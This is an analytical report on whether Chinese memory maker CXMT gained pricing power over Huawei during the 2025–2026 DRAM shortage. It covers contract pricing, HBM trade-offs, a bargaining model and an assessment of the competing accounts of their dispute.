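# CXMT's pricing power over Huawei in memory chips

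## Memory chips, CXMT and Huawei

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese maker of memory chips, which store data in phones, computers and servers. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes telecoms equipment, phones, servers and AI processors, and needs memory for all of them. On 24 July 2026 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT had been raising its prices to Huawei for months and had refused Huawei's demands for relief. CXMT had never made an annual profit before 2025, and a supplier with that record does not normally dictate terms to one of China's largest technology companies. Since then, companies building AI data centres have wanted more memory than the world's factories can make. This shortage raises prices for all buyers, so higher prices alone don't show that CXMT has gained power over Huawei in particular. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of what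 the chips are and how companies buy them.

### The kinds of memory

DRAM is working memory. It holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh its contents constantly and loses them when the power goes off. Servers and PCs now use the DDR5 standard, while phones use LPDDR5X, which draws less power. Server makers usually buy DRAM as modules, which are small circuit boards that each carry several chips. NAND flash is storage. It is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power, and it holds the photographs and apps on a phone. CXMT makes only DRAM. Its counterpart in NAND is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) of Wuhan.

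High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips in stacks of eight, twelve or more. Each stack sits beside an AI processor and has a very wide connection to it. The processor can do no useful work while it waits for data, so the speed of the HBM limits the speed of the whole system.

Ordinary DRAM is close to a commodity. The industry body JEDEC sets the speeds, voltages and connections for each generation, so a buyer can in principle replace one maker's DDR5 with another's. CXMT told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的第二轮问询函的回复* (2025) that because products differ little, a single DRAM maker generally does not price far from the market. A maker that charged well above the market price would lose the order to a rival, provided the rival had chips to sell.

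### How large buyers pay

The contract price is what a large buyer negotiates with a memory maker for a month, a quarter or longer. The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery on the open market. The two can move in opposite directions. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) recorded contract prices for PC memory rising sharply in the same weeks that poor retail sales pulled spot prices down. Spot prices are therefore an unreliable guide to what a company of Huawei's size pays.

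Many large buyers also sign long-term supply agreements, which reserve part of a maker's output for them. These usually ran for a year, with a price review each quarter, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts* reports that buyers used to fix a price for six to twelve months, and that renegotiation moved it within a band of roughly 10%. As memory ran short, the makers abandoned this arrangement and offered contracts of a quarter or even a month. Some of these have "post-settlement" pricing, under which the buyer takes delivery at an agreed price and then pays the difference if the market has risen by the end of the term, while the seller bears the loss if it has fallen.

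By mid-2026 longer contracts had returned, on stricter terms. Micron, the American memory maker, announced 16 agreements on its June results call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). They typically run for five years, or three for automotive customers, and the customer must pay for a set volume whether or not it takes delivery. The largest contracts cap prices at the market level of the second quarter of 2026 and set a floor that, according to Micron, still gives it a better margin than its best quarter in any earlier cycle. Customers have provided guarantees of $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, according to Lichtenberg's *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (2026). TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) also found that such agreements are spreading among large buyers, who therefore rely less on the spot market.

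A "price rise" can therefore mean a higher quote for the next quarter, a settlement payment on chips already delivered, or a seller's attempt to reopen an agreement. Reuters did not report which of these Huawei faced. Reopening a signed agreement would be a much stronger sign of power over the buyer than a higher quote for the next quarter, which would be routine in a rising market.

### Why so few companies make DRAM

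Dozens of companies made DRAM in the early 1980s, according to CXMT's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), its Shanghai listing prospectus. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States now dominate the market. The three took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and CXMT was fourth with 10%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

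A single DRAM factory costs more than $10 billion, and most of the cost is the same whether the factory runs full or half empty. Only a maker with enormous output can spread that cost over enough chips to sell at the market price. Even a large maker can go bankrupt when prices collapse, as Qimonda, then the leading DRAM maker in Europe, did in January 2009.

Patents and access to equipment keep other companies from making DRAM. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company, set out to make DRAM in 2016, the same year as CXMT, and at first moved faster. According to Huxiu's *长鑫“同辈”，福建晋华的命运令人唏嘘* (2026), it relied on technology from a Taiwanese partner, UMC, and planned to process 60,000 wafers a month from 2018. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which chips are made, and a factory's size is usually measured in wafers per month.) Micron sued Fujian Jinhua and UMC over trade secrets in 2017. In October 2018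 the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to deal with it. The suppliers' engineers left the plant on the first day of the controls, and UMC suspended its work two days later. An American court cleared Fujian Jinhua in February 2024, more than five years after it had planned to start production.

Companies already in the business cannot add supply quickly either. On the June call, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, blamed long construction times, a shortage of skilled building workers, permits and the need for more electricity. Micron broke ground on a factory in New York State in January 2026. The company expected chips from it in 2030 and beyond, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). A finished factory also needs time to reach full output. CXMT takes five or six months to turn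 a wafer into a finished product, so wafers started in January reach customers in the summer.

These delays produce the industry's boom-and-bust cycle. When demand jumps, supply cannot keep up and prices soar. The makers all build factories at once, the factories open together some years later, and prices collapse. CXMT's average selling price for its main products fell by 44% in 2023 and rose by 55% in 2024.

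### What HBM takes from ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same kind of wafer and compete for the same factory space, but HBM uses far more of it per bit. Micron said in December 2025 that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same number of bits, and expected the ratio to rise with each generation. S&P Global (2026) gave a ratio of more than three in June, but it took the figure from a Micron briefing, so it is not a separate measurement. Better support comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM on a like-for-like basis.

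At a three-to-one ratio, a maker that moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM produces a tenth less ordinary DRAM for phones and servers, and gets back HBM equal to about a thirtieth of its former output. Part of the reason is HBM's lower yield, the share of chips that work. HBM uses larger chips, which are harder to make without a flaw, and stacking them ruins more. For CXMT's own eight-high HBM, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the chips survive manufacture and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%.

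AI also directly raises demand for ordinary memory. CXMT told the Shanghai exchange that an AI server carries about eight times as much DRAM as a normal one. So the makers were moving wafers away from DDR5 just as their customers wanted more of it.

The shortage eventually changed how profitable HBM was for memory makers compared with DDR5. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, still cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to TrendForce figures that CXMT cited. Although HBM took three times as many wafers to make, it was more profitable at that price. TrendForce expected the price gap to narrow enough to make DDR5 more profitable from the first quarter of 2026. A maker might then want to move wafers back to DDR5, but by December 2025 Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM output.

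CXMT did little to cause the shortage. Its larger rivals diverted factories to HBM, which made other memory scarce, and CXMT was still making mostly that other memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025.

### CXMT

CXMT was founded in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, on 13 June 2016. Its founder, Zhu Yiming, had already built GigaDevice, which designed a different and much smaller class of memory chip and owned no factories. Neither Zhu nor his partner, the city of Hefei, had any DRAM technology. Much of CXMT's came from Qimonda, a defunct chipmaker. Polaris, a Canadian-owned patent firm, bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications in 2015 and licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's managers have also claimed to have some 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.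 Wang and colleagues give more weight to CXMT's hiring. It recruited a senior Qimonda engineer from Germany, Chinese engineers who had worked for American chip companies, and many engineers from South Korea, where prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. CXMT launched its first DDR4 chip in September 2019.

Hefei paid about 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan that CXMT's first phase cost, and kept paying through years of losses. The net loss attributable to shareholders was 8.3 billion yuan in 2022, 16.3 billion in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, and by June 2025 CXMT had accumulated losses of 40.9 billion yuan. The company blamed the cost of new factories and research, made worse by the collapse in prices in 2022 and 2023. Chen (2026) observes in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* that government money financed CXMT's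 entry into the industry and the memory boom now finances its growth.

Who controls CXMT matters for its dealings with Huawei, because a government that favoured both companies could tell one to give the other better terms. CXMT's *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025), an earlier set of answers to the exchange, divides its history into control by the founding team, control by Hefei's state-asset office, and the present period, in which it has no controlling owner. In November 2025 the state-asset office promised in writing not to interfere in CXMT's daily business. State funds together hold well over 30% of the shares, however, and Wang and colleagues suspect the arrangement is meant to reassure foreign investors and export-control officials. Under either account, CXMT could set its own prices from week to week and still comply when Beijing wants something badly enough.

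### Huawei as a buyer

Huawei's phones need LPDDR memory and NAND flash, and its servers need DDR5. Its Ascend processors, which compete with Nvidia's in China, need HBM. Huawei's position as a buyer differs by product.

Phone memory is CXMT's largest business. Mobile devices brought in 64% of the revenue from its main DRAM products in the first half of 2025. CXMT's prospectus names Xiaomi, Transsion, Honor, OPPO and vivo among the phone makers that use its chips, and Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent among the server operators. It does not name Huawei, but this proves little, because the list is openly incomplete and CXMT identifies its five largest direct customers only by letters. CXMT also sold 86% of its output by value through distributors in 2024, and 73% in the first half of 2025. Distributors buy the chips outright and resell them, so a manufacturer can depend heavily on CXMT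 without being its direct customer. The prospectus therefore does not show how much Huawei buys or by what route.

HBM is a narrower market. US rules bar the three large makers from selling the more advanced kinds to China, although some still arrives through third countries. Wang and colleagues think that only Huawei, its domestic rival Cambricon and a few start-ups are likely to adopt CXMT's HBM, and they expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design. The lack of other customers seems to give Huawei some bargaining power, but CXMT can use the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, which yields more than three times as many bits and a higher margin. While DDR5 is scarce, CXMT loses little by making Huawei wait for HBM, unless the government insists otherwise.

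### Scarcity and leverage

Pricing power is a seller's ability to raise its price to a buyer without losing the sale. How much CXMT has over Huawei depends on each company's outside option, its best alternative if the deal fails. Huawei will not pay CXMT more than memory from its next-best source would cost, and CXMT will not accept less than another customer would pay, so the price falls between those limits.

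In a glut, the seller has poor alternatives because unsold chips lose value. CXMT booked 11.5 billion yuan of losses on its inventory in 2023. A shortage improves the seller's alternatives and worsens the buyer's. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) described makers that favoured established long-term clients and cut off others, who then had to buy more expensive modules elsewhere. By the following summer, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026), the makers had the stronger bargaining position because they had so little stock to clear.

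An invented example shows what this does to a price. Suppose that before the shortage another buyer would pay CXMT $150 for a memory module, and that Huawei's best alternative costs $180. A deal between them creates a gain of $30, the difference between the two. If they split it equally, the price is $165. In the shortage the other buyer would pay $1,250 and Huawei's best alternative costs $1,500. The gain is now $250, and an equal split gives a price of $1,375. In general:

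price = seller's alternative + seller's share × (buyer's alternative − seller's alternative)

The price has risen more than eightfold, but CXMT still gets half of the gain. Its pricing power has grown, since it could now charge almost $1,500 before Huawei walked away, up from $180. But scarcity explains the whole increase, because any other maker with modules to sell could do the same to any other buyer in Huawei's position.

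Leverage over Huawei in particular would have to come from something else. CXMT might win a larger share of the gain, perhaps because Huawei needs the modules sooner than CXMT needs the money. Or Huawei might have worse alternatives than other Chinese buyers, for instance because foreign makers will not supply Huawei. The last two rows of the table add these possibilities to the example, again with invented figures.

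| Invented case | Another buyer would pay | Huawei's alternative costs | CXMT's share of the gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $150 | $180 | one half | $165 |
| Shortage alone | $1,250 | $1,500 | one half | $1,375 |
| Shortage, and CXMT wins a larger share | $1,250 | $1,500 | four-fifths | $1,450 |
| Shortage, and Huawei has worse alternatives | $1,250 | $1,700 | one half | $1,475 |

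In these figures, leverage adds $75 or $100 to a price that scarcity had already raised by $1,210. Leverage could be real and still account for a small part of Huawei's bill, so the size of a price rise is poor evidence of it. A refusal to lower the price is also weak evidence. If Huawei asked for the module at $1,000, CXMT would refuse even without leverage over Huawei, because someone else would pay $1,250. A refusal to come down from $1,450 to the $1,375 that similar customers were paying would be much stronger evidence. To distinguish these cases, an outsider would need to compare Huawei's price with what comparable buyers paid for the same product at the same time, but Reuters published no figure for what Huawei pays.

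## What insiders say happened between CXMT and Huawei

Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from a single Reuters article by Fanny Potkin, published three days before CXMT was due to launch its share offering in Shanghai. According to a second story, which reached Europe from Taiwan and China in September, CXMT withdrew Huawei's discounts because Huawei had copied its test data. CXMT charges Huawei more in both versions, but for different reasons. The reason matters because a supplier can refuse a discount to a customer it distrusts without having more power over that customer than over any other.

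### The price rises and the expulsion

Chinese phone makers were struggling to get memory well before the dispute became public. TrendForce's *Memory Crunch Hits China* (2025) cited a report by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that one large domestic brand had recently received 30–40% less memory than it had requested. Huawei and Xiaomi were reportedly turning to Chinese suppliers.

According to Reuters's two sources, CXMT then raised its prices to Huawei over several months. Huawei demanded relief from the rising cost, and CXMT refused. Reuters did not date the first increase, the demand or the refusal. It gave a month for only one event, which took place on CXMT's premises in Hefei in June.

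Engineers from SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking equipment, were helping to maintain machines in the cleanrooms of CXMT's core research and development zone when CXMT ordered them, without warning, to pack up their tools and leave at once. CXMT still had not let them back into the zone when Reuters published its article in late July.

The break was partial. Reuters wrote that "the companies still do business", but it is unclear whether this meant CXMT and SiCarrier or CXMT and Huawei. The ban applied to the research zone, and Reuters did not report whether SiCarrier's engineers still worked on CXMT's production lines.

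### What an equipment engineer can learn

Reuters described SiCarrier as having "deep strategic ties to Huawei" but did not explain who owns it or whether Huawei can give it orders. CXMT could put pressure on Huawei by expelling SiCarrier's engineers if they in effect worked for Huawei, but this would be an odd way to influence memory prices if SiCarrier is only a close partner.

A cleanroom is the part of a chip factory where machines process wafers. Filters keep the air almost free of dust, as a single particle can ruin a chip. Equipment makers often station their engineers there because the machines need frequent adjustment and repair.

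Those engineers can learn a great deal about the customer's process. Making a DRAM chip takes hundreds of steps, and at each one a machine follows a recipe of temperatures, pressures, gases and times that the chipmaker found by long trial and error. The machines store these recipes and logs of what went wrong, and an engineer repairing a machine may need to see both. A rival that buys a finished chip and cuts it open learns much more about the chip's structure than about how its maker achieved a good yield. Secrecy matters even more in a research zone, because nobody can yet buy a chip made with the processes being developed there.

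CXMT faces its own accusations over this kind of knowledge. An engineer who spent 28 years at Samsung and later helped found CXMT testified in a Seoul court that CXMT had taken Samsung's process data, according to Newtalk's *原來中國是這樣「突破」的! 前三星工程師爆料* (2026), which relied on a report in South Korea's *Maeil Business Newspaper*. The claim comes from one witness in a case about leaked technology, but if it is accurate, CXMT's managers know from experience how much process data can help a new competitor.

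Sending SiCarrier's engineers away also had a downside for CXMT. Chinese equipment makers matter more to CXMT now that the US Congress is debating further limits on the chipmaking equipment it can buy. According to *화웨이도 못 깎은 D램 가격…HBM 시대가 키워준 中 CXMT* (박, 2026), Goldman Sachs found that Chinese DRAM lines were rapidly adopting domestic machines. Some plants used them for most steps apart from lithography, which prints the circuit patterns. CXMT therefore had good reason to keep doing business with SiCarrier even while keeping SiCarrier's engineers out of its most sensitive rooms.

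### How much the two sources could know

Reuters appears to have relied on the same two people for every part of the story: the price rises, the refusal, the expulsion and the continuing ban. It called them "familiar with the matter" but did not disclose who employed them, whether they took part in the price talks or whether they were in the cleanroom. For the article as a whole, Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people, including executives, engineers and suppliers, and reviewed 50 policy documents and company disclosures. It cited none of those documents to support its account of the dispute.

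Some of these things would be easier for an insider to learn about than others. The expulsion happened to a whole group of engineers, and their colleagues at SiCarrier would soon have heard about it. Far fewer people take part in price negotiations between Huawei and CXMT, and someone at an equipment maker would probably hear about them only secondhand.

The link between the two events has the weakest support. The two sources told Reuters that SiCarrier's executives had "concluded" that the confrontation resulted from a power struggle between CXMT and Huawei. Reuters quoted nobody at CXMT on why it had sent the engineers away, so the evidence about CXMT's motive is an inference by managers of the company whose staff had to leave. A power struggle could also be about technology, not just prices.

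The sources knew what SiCarrier's executives thought, so one or both may have worked at SiCarrier or close to it. This is a guess, but if it is right, they were better placed to describe the expulsion than the price talks. They also may not have been independent. If both heard about the refusal from the same colleague, the second source would add almost nothing to the first.

Reuters presented the link as firmer than its evidence supported. It wrote in its own voice that the standoff "came to a head" on CXMT's factory floor, and only afterwards attributed the connection to SiCarrier's executives. Other outlets dropped the attribution. The News International's *China's CXMT gains pricing power over Huawei, report says* (2026) said that tensions came to a head in June without mentioning that the executives had inferred this. 박 changed the demand as well. In the Korean version Huawei asked for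 a price cut, but the "relief" in the Reuters article could also have meant a smaller increase. Neither outlet had its own source for the dispute, so their articles do not corroborate it.

Four other people told Reuters that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC now choose their customers and dictate prices, which gives the account some indirect support. An unnamed member of the chip industry made a similar point to 박, asking why CXMT would sell far below the market price while memory was scarce. These comments make it easy to believe that CXMT refused Huawei, but none of these people is on record as confirming it.

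CXMT, Huawei and SiCarrier did not respond to Reuters's questions about the incident. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because CXMT was about to sell shares to the public and Huawei had no obvious reason to publicize that a supplier had turned it down. On this evidence, the expulsion very probably happened and the refusal is plausible, but CXMT's reason for the expulsion is unclear.

### The missing commercial details

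Reuters gave no figure for the price rises and did not name the products. This makes the refusal hard to interpret, because Huawei's alternatives differ from product to product. Two people told Reuters that CXMT had charged more for a 64-gigabyte server module than Samsung's price of roughly $1,240 for a comparable one. Reuters did not identify the buyer, so this does not show what Huawei paid.

The terms of any contract between the two companies are also unknown. 凤凰网's *华为小米长协锁产能！长鑫：产品不低于甚至高于三星和SK海力士* (2026), a post by the technology outlet Kuai Keji on a Chinese news portal, cited unnamed people in the supply chain as saying that Huawei, Xiaomi and other leading Chinese companies had long ago reserved most of CXMT's output through long-term contracts. If that is true, the contracts may have reserved a volume and let the price move with the market, which would make the months of price rises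 routine. Or CXMT may have reopened a price it had already agreed. The post rests on trade rumour, so it may also be wrong.

According to the same post, CXMT had an internal rule against quoting lower prices than Samsung and SK Hynix for equivalent products. Under such a rule, Huawei would have faced the same price floor as every other customer, and CXMT's salespeople could have turned it down without singling it out.

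Reuters did not report volumes either, so it is unclear how much pricing power CXMT had. It had a great deal if Huawei paid more and bought as much as before, but less if Huawei paid more for half the quantity and found the rest elsewhere. Published market figures do not provide Huawei's volumes. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) quoted a supply-chain source who said CXMT's memory was in more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, but that figure excludes Huawei.

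### The allegation about copied data

On 9 September 2026 the German technology site WinFuture published a different explanation for Huawei's higher costs. *Huawei & Speicherhersteller CXMT* (2026) reports that the two companies had worked together on equipment for testing a CXMT subsidiary's products. During the project Huawei allegedly copied all the relevant CXMT test data and gave it to Fujian Jinhua, the rival DRAM maker that American export controls had stopped in 2018. Huawei owns part of Fujian Jinhua, according to WinFuture.

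After CXMT found out, its senior managers reportedly met Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and strongly criticised what Huawei had done. CXMT then decided to stop giving Huawei discounts on memory, when the shortage had made them especially valuable.

Test data would be useful to a competitor. A DRAM maker tests its chips at different speeds, voltages and temperatures to find memory cells that fail. The test records show how many chips work, where on the wafer the others fail and which faults recur. Engineers use these patterns to trace faults to the manufacturing steps that caused them. A rival with the records would learn CXMT's yield and the problems to expect in its own factory. It would still lack the process recipes that fix those problems, and many of the faults would be specific to CXMT's designs and machines.

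Fujian Jinhua had a use for such help. After years at a standstill, it is running again and planned a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month for 2026, according to Huxiu. Huawei had a motive too, since a second Chinese source of DRAM would make it less dependent on CXMT. In July, DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) reported rumours that Huawei was also behind a new DRAM plant in Shenzhen with the state-backed company SwaySure. All this shows why CXMT might have suspected Huawei, but it doesn't show that Huawei copied anything.

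A joint project on testing is also plausible. CXMT reportedly delivered samples of HBM3, which preceded HBM3E, to Huawei and its partners, according to Han and Li in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. A processor designer has to test such memory with its own chips, so the two companies' engineers would have had reason to exchange technical information. However, WinFuture did not mention HBM or name the subsidiary or its products.

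The allegation has very little visible support. WinFuture called it industry rumour and attributed it to reports from China and Taiwan, linking to one that the Taiwanese site TechNews had published the day before. WinFuture cited no witness, document or lawsuit and did not say how many people the story came from. It gave no date for the copying, the meetings or the end of the discounts, and it included no response from Huawei, CXMT or Fujian Jinhua.

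WinFuture also wrote that Huawei had lost CXMT's discounts on both DRAM and NAND flash, but CXMT does not make NAND flash. The error may have arisen as the story was retold, and it does not disprove the rest, but it suggests that nobody checked the details closely. WinFuture put Huawei's share of CXMT's output at about 60%, again without a named source. The meetings with Ren are the most specific part of the story, and very few people could have first-hand knowledge of them.

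### The claim that someone planted the Reuters story

A month before WinFuture's article, China.com's commentary *国内领先科技企供应链主导权之争* (2026) had already blamed the rift on a breach of secrecy. It named none of the companies, but described a large memory maker in Hefei, a leading technology company in Shenzhen and an equipment maker in Shanghai that the Shenzhen company supported. Those descriptions, and the commentary's dating of the news to 24 July, make CXMT and Huawei easy to recognise. The equipment maker is presumably SiCarrier.

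The commentary accepts the outline of the Reuters account, that CXMT had raised prices several times during the year and restricted the access of staff stationed at its plant. According to the commentary, Huawei had tried to gain control over CXMT through the machines in CXMT's factory, to weaken its bargaining position and take more of the profit. This crossed a line on technical secrecy, and CXMT responded by limiting access and turning to other equipment suppliers.

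The writer also accused an unnamed company of ordering customised products from a chip factory and abandoning the order after tying up capacity. According to the writer, the company later failed to get an exclusive design, then took the quarrel to Reuters and other foreign media and arranged for two sources to confirm each other's story. The passage does not name Huawei but clearly implies that it is the company.

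There is little reason to rely on this. The text appeared in a commercial-news column with no named author and came from Jinri Redian, a little-known site. It attributed the accusation only to "information" and sided with CXMT throughout. The detail about two sources could have come from the Reuters article, so it doesn't show inside knowledge.

Huawei might have planted the story in the hope that publicity about CXMT's prices would lead the Chinese government to step in. But the story was unflattering to Huawei, since it showed the company failing to get its way with a domestic supplier. Even if someone close to Huawei did arrange the interviews, the events could still have happened as the sources described. However, such an arrangement would weaken the claim that two people independently confirmed the events, and it would be a reason to expect that the sources left out anything Huawei had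 done to provoke CXMT.

### Whether both accounts can be true

The accounts overlap more than their headlines suggest.

| | Reuters, 24 July | China.com commentary, 7 August | WinFuture, 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | CXMT raised them for months and refused relief | The Hefei company raised them several times | CXMT ended Huawei's discounts |
| Engineers | CXMT ordered SiCarrier's out of its research zone | The Hefei company restricted staff stationed at its plant | No mention |
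| Secrets | No mention | An unspecified breach | Huawei copied test data and gave them to Fujian Jinhua |
| Reason for the rift | A power struggle, as SiCarrier's executives saw it | An attempt to gain control through equipment, and the breach | The copying |
| Basis | Two unnamed people | No identifiable source | Reports that WinFuture called rumour |

All three accounts report that CXMT charged more, and two report that it restricted outside engineers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two later articles could have taken these events from the Reuters report and built a new explanation around them. Only WinFuture's article makes the claim about test data and Fujian Jinhua. It does not mention SiCarrier, so any connection between the testing project and the engineers in the cleanroom is speculation.

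The accounts are compatible. In one possible sequence, CXMT raised prices for all its customers as memory ran short, and Huawei asked to keep its old discount. CXMT, which had meanwhile discovered the copying, refused the discount and removed engineers with ties to Huawei from the place where it kept its most valuable secrets. SiCarrier's executives knew about the price dispute but perhaps not the copying, and concluded that their staff had been caught up in a power struggle. In that case, every event Reuters reported would be accurate, but the executives would have understood only part of the cause.

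CXMT and Huawei may instead have quarrelled over prices first, and CXMT may then have begun to see the engineers as a risk. That suspicion could have started a rumour of theft even if no theft took place. WinFuture gives no dates, so it is impossible to tell which order is right. If the copying came to light only after June, it cannot explain the expulsion or the earlier price rises.

The expulsion by itself fits a concern about secrecy somewhat better than a dispute over prices. CXMT kept the engineers out of its research zone but, as far as Reuters reported, did not cut off business with their employer, which is how a company worried about its secrets would act. The expulsion makes less sense as a bargaining move, because CXMT was already getting the prices it wanted and gave up some help with maintenance. But it could also have been a warning to Huawei, and CXMT could have had both motives.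 If engineers from other equipment makers also had to leave, CXMT was probably tightening security in general. If only SiCarrier's did, the tie to Huawei was probably the reason, though CXMT could still have been thinking of either prices or secrets.

Huawei could instead have lost its discount because CXMT no longer needed to offer one. CXMT used to attract customers by charging less than its foreign competitors, but other buyers were losing that advantage too. A person close to Samsung told Yicai that some of CXMT's phone memory now cost nearly as much as its competitors' products. Someone in the industry could later have connected Huawei's lost discount to a quarrel about data.

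Losing a discount is also weaker evidence of CXMT's leverage over Huawei than paying above the market price would be. In the earlier invented example, comparable buyers paid $1,375 for a memory module during the shortage. Suppose Huawei had been paying $1,275 because of a $100 discount. If CXMT withdrew the discount, Huawei would face a $100 price rise that CXMT refused to reverse, much as Reuters's sources described, but it would still pay no more than comparable buyers.

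## What happened to memory prices across the market

A year before the dispute with Huawei became public, CXMT was still selling some of its memory cheaply. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker reportedly mulls DDR4 hike prices* described a plan to raise prices for DDR4, the standard before DDR5, after "months of aggressive discounting". Demand had steadied, and the larger makers were turning to newer products. By the following summer, CXMT charged almost as much as those makers and, according to Reuters, more than Samsung for one server product. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had also raised their prices several times over, so most of CXMT's increase was market-wide, and only the part that closed the gap with the larger makers was specific to CXMT.

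CXMT had good reason to stop discounting DDR4 when it did. TrendForce forecast that contract prices in the third quarter of 2025 would rise 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 40–45% for consumer DDR4, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*. Taiwanese makers couldn't produce enough DDR4 to meet demand, and suppliers gave servers priority. Consumer electronics makers placed smaller orders and had little bargaining power.

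### Contract prices by quarter

The table shows TrendForce's figures for quarterly price changes in ordinary DRAM (everything except HBM) and phone memory. The last column gives Counterpoint's price for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 server module.

| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Forecast or result | Phone memory | 64 GB server module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +10–15% | Forecast | – | $255 |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Result | – | $450 |
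| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Result | – | $927 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | Forecast | +70–83% (forecast) | – |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | Forecast | +8–13% (forecast) | $1,500 (forecast) |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast | Smaller rise than in Q3 (forecast) | – |

Forecasters badly underestimated the early part of the boom, so their forecasts call for caution. TrendForce first expected a rise of 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. At the end of October, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (TrendForce, 2025) raised this to 18–23%. The actual rise was 45–50%, according to later TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq (2026). Counterpoint also underestimated the price of the server module. According to Aigazine, it expected about $700 by March 2026. The first-quarter price was $927, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), and by March sellers were already charging $1,135, which became the starting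 point for second-quarter talks.

Memory prices rose most steeply in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* called the rise of 90–95% a record, and Counterpoint independently put the quarter's increase at 80–90%, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*. Operators of large data centres accepted higher prices to secure supply for AI, and TrendForce found that other customers then did the same to keep their share of the output. Server memory prices rose faster than the average, and the price of the server module Counterpoint tracks more than doubled that quarter.

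Phone memory prices also surged in the spring. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) forecast that prices for LPDDR4X, the older phone memory standard, would rise at least 70–75% in the second quarter. A summary of the release, *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026), gave a forecast of 78–83% for LPDDR5X. Samsung made most of its increase in one step, while SK Hynix planned to raise prices more gradually.

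Phone makers then began to resist. In August, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) described a "tug of war" over third-quarter prices. Brands had accepted almost any quote in the first half of the year, but now they held 12 to 14 weeks of stock and could wait. Counterpoint Research's *Global Memory Price Tracker and Forecast, August 2026* (2026) reported that DRAM had overtaken the processor as the most expensive part of a premium phone.

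Server memory prices rose more slowly for a different reason. Several American cloud companies had signed long-term agreements with price caps, as TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) explained in July. By the fourth quarter, these caps covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). These averages therefore combine capped prices with the higher prices that buyers without an agreement might have to pay.

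This timing makes CXMT's treatment of Huawei look less unusual. If TrendForce's second-quarter forecast was roughly right, the average contract price tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Even a customer on good terms with its supplier would have faced months of price rises. Phone makers generally had little success resisting them before the summer, so it would have been ordinary for CXMT to refuse Huawei relief in that period.

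Sellers with no special leverage over Huawei also did well. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis saw strong price rises among makers of DDR5, DDR4 and even the older DDR3. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose by 60% at the Taiwanese maker Nanya and by 74% for the DRAM that PSMC, a smaller Taiwanese maker, sells under its own name. Revenue also depends on how many chips a company ships, so these figures don't measure price directly. But scarcity explains such broad gains much better than any one seller's leverage does.

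### Checking the two most quoted figures

News reports often cite a 58–63% rise in memory prices for the second quarter of 2026. This figure is a forecast, not a record of what buyers paid. It comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), published on 31 March, the day before the quarter began.

Later revenue figures make the forecast plausible. DRAM industry revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter, to about $154.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TrendForce had expected little growth in the number of bits shipped, so most of the increase probably came from higher prices. The comparison is inexact because total revenue includes HBM, which the forecast excludes.

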